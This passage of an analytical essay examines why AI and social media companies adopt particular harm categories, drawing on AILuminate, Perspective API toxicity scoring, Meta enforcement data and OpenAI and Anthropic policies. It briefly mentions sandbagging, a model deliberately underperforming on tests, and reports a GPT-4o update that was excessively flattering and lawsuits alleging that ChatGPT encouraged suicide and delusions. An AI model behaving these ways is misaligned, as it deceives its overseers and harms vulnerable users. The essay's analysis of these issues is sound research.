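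Feasibility also changed what the seven tests contained. The designers kept to clear-cut prompts, so the annotators found the work fairly straightforward and agreed unanimously on 85% of the answers. The designers excluded questions whose danger depends on who is asking, such as "What games do 15 year old boys like?", which could come from a parent buying a present or from an adult planning to groom a child. They also wanted each prompt to belong to exactly one category, so they wrote no weapons prompts that involved terrorism, although they acknowledged that the two often go together. The published list of categories would look the same if the tests had included these cases. Detectability probably removes difficult cases from a category more often than it changes the list of categories.

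### What the next versions tested

Version 1.0 covered all six missing subjects within about a year, but it had one category fewer than the earlier list because it put elections under specialised advice. The table compares the definitions that Vidgen and colleagues drafted with the version 1.0 rules that Ghosh and colleagues published.

| Hazard | What made an answer hazardous in the 2024 draft | What makes an answer fail in version 1.0 |
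|---|---|---|
| Elections | Incorrect facts about electoral systems or voting | Advice on elections without a disclaimer |
| Specialised advice | Financial, medical or legal advice, or a claim that something dangerous is safe | Such advice without a disclaimer, or a claim that something dangerous is safe |
| Defamation | A verifiably false statement likely to injure a person's reputation | The same, for living people only |
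| Privacy | Sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's security | The same |
| Intellectual property | A possible violation of someone's rights, or direct encouragement to violate them | A possible violation of someone's rights |
| Sexual content | Erotica, including depictions of sexual behaviour | Pornography or erotic chat |

Elections provide the best evidence in these documents for the detectability view. The draft definition was about false information, such as the wrong date for a vote. Under version 1.0, annotators check whether the answer gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, and are instructed in the guide not to evaluate accuracy. A chatbot therefore passes if it sends voters to the wrong polling station but adds that they should verify the information, and fails if it names the right one without a warning. The rule is attractive because anyone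 can check for a disclaimer, in any country, without knowing anything about its elections, but it doesn't measure whether the information is false. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this gap for medicine, listing inaccurate advice among the hazards that the benchmark ignores.

The designers kept a factual test for defamation, which still depends on whether a statement is verifiably false, but gave it up for advice. The view does not readily explain this difference. Perhaps defamation would not make sense as a category without falsehood, whereas advice without a disclaimer at least resembles a real failing.

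The AILuminate benchmark does not include bias among its twelve hazards. A single answer seldom reveals bias, because the evidence lies in how a chatbot treats comparable people across many answers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the benchmark tests one prompt and one answer at a time, so version 1.1 excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction, such as bias. Version 1.1 came out in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). It added a language but kept the same twelve hazards.

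A separate group within the project has been working on a test for bias. To make the work tractable, they limited it to stereotypes about men and women in English-speaking American settings. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as one about girls and ballet and one about boys and ballet, and compare how positive the answers sound. The test therefore uses tone as a proxy for stereotyping, and stereotyping as a proxy for bias. If it joins the benchmark under the name "bias", users will need to know that it covers only a small part of the subject.

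### Matching known files and predicting new ones

Social media companies faced the same problem earlier and on a larger scale. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach divide the companies' tools into two kinds. Matching tools compare an upload with a database of files already judged. Predictive tools estimate whether new content belongs in a category, as OpenAI's moderation classifier does.

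Matching relies on hashes, short strings of data computed from a file. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which record features such as shapes or sound frequencies and remain similar when someone crops an image or adds a watermark. After a gunman live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch in 2019, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of the attempts automatically, with the help of hashes for some 800 versions. The other 300,000 or so got through at first, although the company was looking for that specific video.

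With matching, a category can be highly detectable even when nobody agrees on its definition. The meaning of "terrorism" is heavily contested, but a database of propaganda videos contains only the items that its contributors chose to include. Facebook reported that it removed 99.6% of terrorist propaganda proactively, but Gorwa and colleagues point out that its takedown figures covered only Islamic State and al-Qaeda, so the category it measured was narrower than the one it published. Copyright went through a similar change. YouTube's Content ID finds audio and video that match a rights holder's files but can't tell whether a parody or a lesson is allowed to use them, so in practice "infringing" comes to mean "contains matching material".

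These cases show that detection reshapes categories, but they do not support the idea that it selects them. YouTube began experimenting with matching in 2006, anticipating pressure from the entertainment industry, and the media company Viacom soon sued it. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft set up their joint counter-terrorism body after making commitments to the European Commission. In both areas, the demand came first and the companies then built the means of detection. Something similar happened with hate speech in Myanmar, where Facebook improved its Burmese-language classifiers after a public controversy, and takedowns from automated flags rose by 39% in six months.

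### How detection rates differ by category

Meta's enforcement reports allow a rough comparison between categories. They give a "proactive rate", the share of the content Meta acted on that its systems found before any user reported it. In the first report, for early 2018, the rate was 96% for adult nudity, 86% for graphic violence and 38% for hate speech. When Meta added bullying and harassment later that year, the rate was about 15%. By the end of 2020, the rate had risen to 97% for hate speech and 49% for bullying and harassment.

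A proactive rate leaves out everything that neither the software nor a user found, so it doesn't measure recall. It can also rise simply because users report less. Still, nudity was easy to detect, while harassment was the hardest category for Meta in 2018 and among the hardest for OpenAI in 2022. Meta explained that bullying is personal and depends on context, so detecting it often requires a report from the person concerned.

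Yet Meta published a bullying category when its systems were finding about one in seven of the cases it acted on. It could do so because its users include the victims, who can report what a classifier misses. A company that sells access to a language model cannot rely on such reports, because the person whom a generated message will torment is not in the conversation. This difference may explain OpenAI's caution over harassment better than the AUPRC scores do. It also limits the detectability view, because how well a classifier must work depends on the company's other ways of finding the harm.

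In January 2025 Meta announced that it would concentrate automated detection on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe ones. Lower proactive rates for hate speech or bullying since then don't necessarily mean that its classifiers got worse. Meta stopped looking for some violations it could detect but kept the categories.

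### Measurability as a written requirement

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, makes measurability one of five criteria that a risk must meet to become a tracked category. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for severe harm. The risk must also be plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

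The same revision dropped persuasion, one of the four categories in the earlier beta version. OpenAI had been testing its models for persuasion and publishing the results, and had rated both GPT-4o and o1 as medium risk in that category, so the history doesn't support the idea that it dropped persuasion because it could not measure it. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's focus on a specific kind of severe harm, and that it would deal with the problem by other means, including its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. The criteria of severity and irreversibility seem a more likely obstacle than measurability, because the damage from persuasion tends to be gradual and spread over many people.

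The framework is an example of an openly stated rule about detectability. OpenAI keeps a second list, of "research categories", for risks that could be severe but do not yet meet the criteria. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A risk can therefore be listed publicly before anyone can measure it properly. The moderation classifier has no equivalent list, and only a footnote in the 2022 paper revealed that harassment was still to be added.

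### Whether consistent labels distort a category

There is a good argument for letting labelling shape the categories, although much of this evidence sounds like a criticism of companies for not defining harms first. A company that blocks people's messages or bans their accounts owes them the same treatment as others who did the same thing, and it can't provide that if its annotators read the rule in different ways. A category that people cannot apply consistently is a poor basis for punishing anyone, however serious the harm behind it, and courts dislike vague laws for much the same reason. On this argument, OpenAI was right to hold back the harassment category, and the calibration sessions and harmless levels helped make the rule fair. Markov and colleagues say that clear and concrete rules minimise subjective judgement.

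The reply is more convincing when annotators disagree because of bad instructions than when they disagree because they know different things. Markov and colleagues cite a study of hate speech by Waseem (2016), in which Waseem, amateur annotators and experts agreed only 14% of the time, mostly because the annotators did not see hate speech where Waseem did. A majority vote makes such labels consistent by discarding the view of the minority, who may be the people the category is meant to protect. Markov and colleagues accept that this can mute the opinions of marginalised groups. They also cite Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), who trained models on each annotator's separate labels and got results at least as good as with a single merged label. Annotators therefore do not all have to agree for a classifier to work, but a company still has to decide whose judgement to act on.

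A rule can also be consistent but unjust. Gorwa and colleagues describe a Facebook policy that formally treated all racial categories equally but gave no protection to "sub-categories" such as black children. Annotators who agreed perfectly would only have applied this unequal rule more reliably. Gorwa and colleagues also argue that even a perfectly accurate classifier of toxic speech would affect groups unequally, because it must be built on some definitions of offence rather than others.

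Fairness to users does not justify the MLCommons rule on elections. The benchmark punishes nobody, so inconsistent labels would only have made its grades somewhat less precise, and annotators with access to official voting information could have checked many of the answers. Checking for disclaimers took less work and could be done everywhere. A company that chooses a chatbot by its grade for specialised advice will learn how often the chatbot adds a warning, but not whether it gets the date of the election right.

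## The view that categories are inherited from earlier products: the case of toxicity

The MLCommons rule on disclaimers may have been a compromise when its designers wrote it, but later developers have a reason to keep it. Existing chatbots have been graded under it, so anyone who changes it can no longer compare a new chatbot with them. According to the inheritance view, many harm categories persist for similar reasons. Once people have built a category into tools, datasets and comparisons, later systems adopt it whether or not it suits them.

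An old category usually comes with labelled examples, which make it easier to detect, so it can be hard to tell whether companies and researchers use it because they inherited it or because they can detect it. But if they inherit categories, some definitions should contain features that made sense only in the earlier product.

Toxicity is the best-documented example. Perspective API is a free service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 for comment sections, and researchers later made it the usual measure of harmful text from language models.

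### How a standard outlasts its purpose

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, made the general argument by studying systems such as the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors use to record causes of death. They distinguish a classification, a set of boxes for sorting things, from a standard, a set of agreed rules that several communities share over time. One person's email folders are a classification that their owner can rearrange in an afternoon. But a country that changed its categories for causes of death would find it hard to compare its figures with other countries' or with its own earlier ones.

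According to Bowker and Star, nothing guarantees that the best standard will win. A standard may succeed because it builds on the equipment and practices people already have (an installed base), because it was marketed better at the outset, or because gatekeepers favoured it. Once established, it is difficult and expensive to change. Still, officials have revised the classification of diseases roughly every ten years since the 1890s.

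Bowker and Star also argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They think this is unavoidable and not bad in itself, but dangerous, especially because people stop noticing the categories they rely on. For example, hospital records used to leave out much of what nurses did, and one nurse complained that "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room."

Precise figures can hide such choices. Statistics on infant deaths require a rule for when life begins, so a committee based one on the baby's weight and the number of attempted breaths. The rule made the figures more exact but did not settle the moral dispute. Bowker and Star borrow a phrase for this, "the substitution of precision for validity", which also fits a toxicity score with two decimal places.

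### A definition made for comment sections

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs Perspective's history from interviews, documentation and published code. The project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that began in 2014 and was aimed largely at women in the video game industry. The group concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. Jigsaw cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed.

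This diagnosis shaped Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. To get training data, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, including some from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The workers saw each comment without the conversation around it, so they couldn't tell whether a comment like "Nobody asked you" was a joke between friends or the latest of twenty insults. They also had to guess whether a comment would make someone leave, because they weren't shown whether anyone did.

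Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the public definition joins its two conditions with "and", whereas the instructions to the workers accepted either one. A crude joke that drives no one out of the thread is toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition, and so is a politely worded message that frightens someone away. People who used the score were therefore relying on labels that didn't match the definition Jigsaw had given them.

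The link between toxicity and users leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which people spent less time on social media when toxic content was removed from their feeds. Toxic comments apparently keep some readers reading and drive others away, so the effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

Perspective's second set of labels came from The New York Times, which shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, with its moderators' tags. The tags covered attacks on an article's author or another commenter, as well as incoherent or unsubstantial comments. The moderators had made them for their own work, long before anyone planned to train a classifier. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, recalled that most rejected comments carried the single tag "inflammatory", and that the team would probably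 have used finer tags had it known about this later use.

Jigsaw turned the tags into scores that anyone could use. One score estimates how likely the newspaper's moderators were to reject a comment, and Rieder and Skop found that other news outlets used it to promote high-quality discussion. Those outlets adopted one newspaper's editorial standards without having to write their own.

### From comments to language models

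In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the comment score to test language models. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each in half. A model received the first half as a prompt and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Perspective scored the continuations, and those above 0.5 counted as toxic. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

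Gehman and colleagues used Perspective's automatic score because they had too much text for people to label. To check the score, three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 continuations by GPT-2, an earlier model. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human texts and 80% of the machine texts. The gap could be chance in samples this small, but the correlation between their judgements and the scores was also lower for the machine texts, at 0.65 compared with 0.83. The score seems to have worked less well on text unlike the comments Jigsaw had trained it on.

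The definition also fitted the new task badly, because a model that completes half a sentence from a web page is not taking part in a discussion that anyone could leave. Researchers still kept the wording, as the inheritance view predicts. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google language model, used the same prompts and described Perspective's score as the probability that a text would seem rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make people want to leave a conversation.

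OpenAI researchers also used Perspective. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), they averaged its scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threat and insult. A calmly worded threat could therefore get a lower average than a string of insults. The researchers knew that Perspective's scores were biased against some groups, and they also hired people to rate the outputs against a written description of the behaviour they wanted.

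The score then became part of HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many language models on the same tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, defends the choice of Perspective on the grounds that other researchers had analysed it thoroughly and knew its limitations. The designers preferred it to newer detectors that might have been better but were largely unproven. They acknowledged having no precise definition of toxicity, partly because they wanted one measurement for very different tasks. They therefore started from a measuring tool rather than a definition, and wrote that their account of toxicity could be no better than their way of measuring it.

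Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, and in 29 to filter training data. Another 83 treated it mainly as a system to test, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 18 were critiques. Hartmann and colleagues attribute much of this uptake to path dependence, in which a choice becomes more attractive because others have already made it. Researchers who used Perspective could compare their results with those of earlier papers, and each new paper gave later researchers more reason to use it.

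They also report facts that suggest a simpler explanation. Researchers may have chosen Perspective on merit, regardless of what others were using. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. It did poorly at finding hate speech in realistic tests, but academic models did worse. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because it leaves out researchers who considered Perspective and chose something else.

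### Old text, new scores

A shared measure was useful mainly for comparing results, which required the measure to stay the same. Jigsaw kept retraining the model behind the score, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic in 2020 no longer did, while 232 had moved the other way. The researchers put the overall fall in toxic prompts at 49%, although their totals, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

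HELM had the same problem within about six months of its launch, because it kept the scores that each model's outputs had received when the model was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the share of toxic text changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models at the top of the ranking hardly moved. The rescoring therefore casts more doubt on fine distinctions between models than on their broad order.

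Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, since moderators need a classifier that keeps up with new slurs and corrects known biases. Researchers, however, need the same text to get the same score from year to year. Jigsaw could have served both groups by keeping old versions available, but users could not choose to stay on one. Researchers therefore inherited partly just a name, because what counted as a "toxic" prompt changed between 2020 and 2023.

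### One tool as filter and grader

A biased measure does more damage when developers use it twice. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop that begins when a developer scores a large collection of web text with Perspective and removes whatever it flags. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering this way. Perspective too often gives overly high scores to harmless text in African-American English and to harmless text by and about gay and transgender people. The filter therefore removes a disproportionate amount of this writing, and the model has less of it to learn from.

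The developer then grades the finished model with Perspective. A model that rarely writes in African-American English sets off fewer false alarms, so this loss improves its score. Perspective also tends to make the opposite error, missing hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. These remarks pass through the filter, the model may learn to imitate them, and Perspective tends to miss the imitations during grading.

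A fixed threshold makes excessive filtering more likely. Gehman and colleagues read Perspective's score as a probability, so that 0.5 would mean an even chance that a text is toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise look much as they did in that dataset, the probability in ordinary text depends on the score *s* and the prevalence *p*:

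probability = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*))

If 2% of texts are toxic, a text with a score of 0.5 has only a 2% chance of being toxic, and one with a score of 0.9 has about a 16% chance. A developer who removes everything near 0.5 will mostly discard harmless text. The distortion is smaller for continuations of toxic prompts, because far more of those continuations are toxic.

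An experiment by Gehman and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret results from such a loop. They trained GPT-2 further on documents that Perspective had rated as non-toxic, then graded its output with Perspective. The share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Much of that improvement may be real, but Perspective's scores can't be used to determine how much came from avoiding words that Perspective wrongly penalises. Gehman and colleagues acknowledged that the detector's biases limited their conclusions and warned that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors.

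The evidence for each part of the loop is better than the evidence for the whole. Hartmann and colleagues say they rely on qualitative evidence and their survey. They did not train models with and without the filter to measure how much the errors grow. The survey counts papers that filtered data and papers that graded models, so it doesn't establish how many models went through both filtering and grading.

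### The case for a shared measure

Much of what critics know about Perspective's faults comes from Jigsaw. Its researchers reported that Perspective rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. To measure the problem, they drew up a list of 51 identity terms, which covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but, as Rieder and Skop note, not social class. They also added Wikipedia articles containing such terms to the training data, to give the classifier examples of the words in harmless text. Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce the bias further.

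Hartmann and colleagues concede that Perspective's openness affects their verdict. Companies that publish less about their classifiers attract less criticism, so Perspective may not have been worse than tools that outsiders couldn't examine. HELM's designers made a similar and reasonable argument that readers can adjust for a measure's known faults, but not for the unknown faults of a newer classifier that few people have tested.

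Moving a moderation tool into a new setting can also work. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) discusses classifiers that warn people before they send a message, although developers first designed such tools for messages already posted. In one evaluation of Twitter's warnings, people deleted 9% of the offensive tweets and revised 22%. Warner and colleagues then asked 18 people, including moderators and experts on online hate, to imagine such warnings in a phone keyboard. The participants worried that some users would make a game of getting high scores, or use the warnings to learn how to escape detection. Accuracy on old comments would not have predicted these problems, which come from the new setting.

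### The end of Perspective

Google will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and Jigsaw is turning to new challenges. Jigsaw offers users no direct help in moving to another service. The notice gives no figures on demand, but at its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

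Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped the project. Without it, researchers will no longer be able to give a new model a score comparable with the old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these can't be used to score new text.

The closure of Jigsaw's service qualifies Bowker and Star's point about inertia. The company that owns a standard may be able to abandon it easily, even though changing it is difficult for the people who depend on it. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will still outlast the service, because Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. According to its documentation, Detoxify rates profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

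### What the product lists took over

Inheritance explains research on language models better than it explains the lists that companies give to developers. Google's lists contain the clearest trace of Perspective. The wording changed gradually as it moved from one product to the next:

| Where the definition appears | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perspective, instructions to crowd workers | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments, or others somewhat likely to make a user leave |
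| Perspective, public definition | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave |
| *GLaM* | Text that is rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make people want to leave |
| PaLM interface, "toxic" | Rude, disrespectful or profane content |
| Gemini guide, "hate speech" | Rude, disrespectful or profane content |

The similarity doesn't prove that Google's staff copied an older definition of toxic comments, but copying would explain why their definition of hate speech begins with rudeness and leaves out protected groups. Few people who set out to define hate speech would do that.

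Meta first left defamation and elections out of Llama Guard, then added them to match the MLCommons standard despite a known problem with detection. This also fits the view, although Meta took the categories from a benchmark and not from an earlier product.

Inheritance explains OpenAI's 2022 list least well. The company's researchers had used Perspective the year before, and they compared their new classifier with it, but they gave the classifier no toxicity label. Perspective's narrower scores for identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit text do resemble OpenAI's categories for hate, harassment and sexual content. This resemblance could be a sign of inheritance, but both companies could also have taken these categories from social media rules or from ordinary ideas about abuse. Self-harm, on which OpenAI spent much effort, has no counterpart among Perspective's scores.

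Other categories had no forerunner in comment moderation. Meta could not have inherited its category for code interpreter abuse from newspaper comment sections, because they did not run programs. Advice on wrongdoing, which OpenAI labels "illicit", matters much more in a product that answers questions than in one that hosts arguments, and a classifier built to detect rudeness is unlikely to flag it.

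## The view that categories follow incidents

According to the incident view, companies create categories that have no forerunner in an earlier product in response to specific incidents. A user complains, a newspaper reports an embarrassing mistake, or a family sues, and the company writes a rule for that case and others like it. Scholars of content moderation developed this account by studying social media companies, whose rules grew from a page of notes into long manuals.

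If the view is right, companies should add or split categories soon after a visible failure, and the new wording should show traces of the case that prompted it. Companies should also narrow a rule after a scandal over something they wrongly removed. Harms that never cause a scandal should stay off the lists, however serious they are.

### Rules made from complaints

For *The New Governors* (2018), Klonick interviewed people who wrote the early rules at Facebook and YouTube. Charlotte Willner, who moderated content at Facebook before late 2008, recalled that most of the training came down to "Feel bad? Take it down". Dave Willner, who joined a new moderation team there in 2009, found about a page of things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", with no explanation of why.

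YouTube's rules also began as a single page, in 2006. The next year the company applied its rule against violence and removed a video of a man being beaten. The man turned out to be an Egyptian protester, and the video was evidence of a human rights abuse. Nicole Wong, a lawyer at YouTube's owner, Google, told Klonick that the video had no title and the company had no way of knowing what it was. YouTube restored it and wrote what Wong called "another exception to the no-violence rule". By 2011 YouTube's moderators worked from a booklet that the company regularly revised, and many of the new rules were exceptions to old ones.

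The interviews also support the detectability view. YouTube's uploads more than doubled between 2009 and 2011, and it had outsourced some of the moderation, so it needed rules that strangers could apply quickly. Dave Willner gave a similar reason for rewriting Facebook's rules, saying that forty college students told to delete racist speech would not agree on what was racist. His first draft was about 15,000 words long and extended the logic of the old one-page list. Past cases supplied much of the content of these rules, but the companies wrote them in such detail because they had so many moderators and so much to moderate.

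Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, make the broadest claim about the influence of complaints. They write that, without a common standard, platforms' rules are "largely shaped by users who report abuse they have experienced firsthand", and partly by the needs of police forces. They offer no data, but they worked at a company that built tools for detecting abuse, so they had some basis for the claim.

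They built their own typology by combining the published rules of six platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and Discord, with a human rights treaty and advice from civil society and health organisations. It divides hate and harassment into six types, including insults, threats of violence and doxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them). If users' complaints shaped the platforms' rules, they also helped shape this typology, and anyone who trains a classifier on it will inherit categories that began with complaints from other companies' users.

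But the people who complain may not be typical users. *Custodians of the Internet* (Gillespie, 2018) describes the "flag" button as a way for platforms to learn of problems their policy teams did not foresee. Platforms publish almost nothing about who uses it, and Gillespie guesses that a tiny minority of users submit most of the flags. One analysis of harassment reports to Twitter found that most were mistaken, false or attempts at trolling, and that half of the genuine ones came from bystanders.

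Companies also decide whose complaints should change a rule. A YouTube representative told Gillespie that flags surged whenever the site opened in a new country, and attributed this to new users not yet knowing the rules. Gillespie points out that YouTube could have treated the flags as evidence of what people there found unacceptable. A complaint is therefore the kind of incident that can shape categories only if the company takes it as a reason to reconsider its rules.

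### How Facebook's nudity rule acquired its exceptions

Facebook's one-page list included nudity from the start, so no scandal was needed to add it, but applying the category led to scandals. In 2008 mothers protested online and outside the company's offices because Facebook was removing photographs of breastfeeding. Facebook replied that it allowed most such photographs and removed only those with a fully exposed breast. Moderators could apply this rule in seconds, but it did not satisfy the protesters, who objected to classing the pictures as indecent at all.

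In 2013 women who had had breast cancer petitioned Facebook over the removal of photographs of mastectomy scars, and the company confirmed that it would allow such photographs. By March 2015 its public standards still restricted pictures of women's nipples but made explicit exceptions for breastfeeding, mastectomy scars, and paintings and sculptures of nudes. Two of these exceptions closely match the protests.

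The next exception began in 2016, when Facebook removed *The Terror of War*, Nick Ut's Vietnam War photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack, from a post by the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland. The newspaper *Aftenposten* published a front-page open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and Facebook also deleted the picture from the page of Norway's prime minister. On 9 September Facebook reversed its decision, citing the photograph's historical importance. Six weeks later it announced that it would begin to allow more material that was newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if that material broke its rules.

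This last change affected much more than nudity, because a newsworthiness exception can also apply to violence or hate speech. Yet the nudity category kept its name and its place on the list through eight years of controversy. The incident view explains the category's exceptions very well, but it does little to explain why the category exists.

### Deaths, delusions and emotional reliance

AI companies get fewer complaints of this kind. A user who is becoming dependent on a chatbot, or whose delusions it confirms, may be pleased with the conversation and is unlikely to report it. The company may first learn of the harm from a bereaved family or a journalist, so reports tend to come late and involve the worst cases.

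However, OpenAI had identified the problem before any family sued the company. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, discussed emotional reliance as a possible effect on society. Early testers had written to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, using phrases such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI called for further study but did not report a test for emotional reliance.

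Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it within days. In May it acknowledged that it had not been testing specifically for this behaviour before release. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide on 11 April. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation.

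OpenAI published its post on helping people in crisis on the day the Raine suit was filed. The post referred to recent "heartbreaking cases" and admitted that OpenAI's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On 27 October, OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. It reported results for both new categories when it released GPT-5.1 on 12 November.

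A model that had passed OpenAI's existing tests did badly on the new ones, which covered a harm the existing tests had missed. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, OpenAI's automated grader found that the earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October update. For emotional reliance, the figures were 50% and 97%. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, so these rates do not describe ordinary use, and it wrote both the standard and the grader.

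Detectability does not easily explain why OpenAI added the tests. Even the clinicians who judged the replies shared only a loose standard, and signs of dependence can be spread over weeks of messages. OpenAI added the tests two months after a widely publicized lawsuit. The incident view explains this timing better than the other views do, although the earlier system card suggests that OpenAI already had the category in mind and the deaths made it more urgent.

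The effect on its other lists was much smaller. OpenAI's moderation classifier already had its self-harm labels before the Raine case, and it has gained no labels since, including for delusions or emotional reliance. One reason may be that the classifier scores a piece of text, whereas reliance is a pattern in someone's life. Developers who build companion apps on OpenAI's models therefore have no ready-made score for emotional reliance, although the problem is likely to be acute in those apps.

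More lawsuits followed the tests of October 2025, too late to have caused them, though they could affect what OpenAI does next. Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in November 2025, some over suicides and others over delusions. Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says that it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups.

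They also came five weeks before OpenAI's current usage policy took effect on 20 November 2026. But OpenAI had already grouped suicide, self-harm and disordered eating in its October 2025 policy, so the timing does not show that the attorneys general prompted the current policy's line on those subjects.

### Anthropic's usage policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic keeps old versions of its usage policy online, so readers can check whether a "new" section contains new rules. The table follows five subjects through four versions.

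| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Under abusive or fraudulent content | Under privacy and identity | Own section | Own section |
| Fake accounts and covert campaigns | Under deceptive content | Spread over four sections | Spread over four sections | Own section |
| Political campaigning | Banned for businesses | Banned for everyone | Allowed unless deceptive, disruptive or aimed at targeting voters | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive |
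| Biological weapons | Covered by a general rule on weapons | Covered by a general rule on weapons | Named | Named, with a rule on making biological agents more dangerous |
| Cruelty to AI models | No rule | No rule | No rule | Banned if sustained and needless |

**Computer intrusion.** Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced the section on computer compromise on 15 August 2025. Anthropic said it added the section because it had released tools that let Claude write software and operate a computer with little supervision, and because its first report on misuse, in March, had described malicious software and attacks made with Claude's help. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already prohibited gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, and the June 2024 version did the same in two lines about privacy. The current section expands that ban into eight rules, on matters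 such as intercepting communications and building tools that attack many systems at once.

The most dramatic public cases came after the announcement. Later in August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets. If Anthropic had written the section a few months later, nearly everyone would have assumed that these attacks prompted it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic already knew of the August case when it drafted the section.

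**Deceptive campaigns.** The 2026 revision offers the strongest evidence in Anthropic's record for the incident view. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and about forty of its pages concern influence operations. Four weeks later, the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) cited its findings that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic explained that it had already banned this, but the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so it gathered them into a single section.

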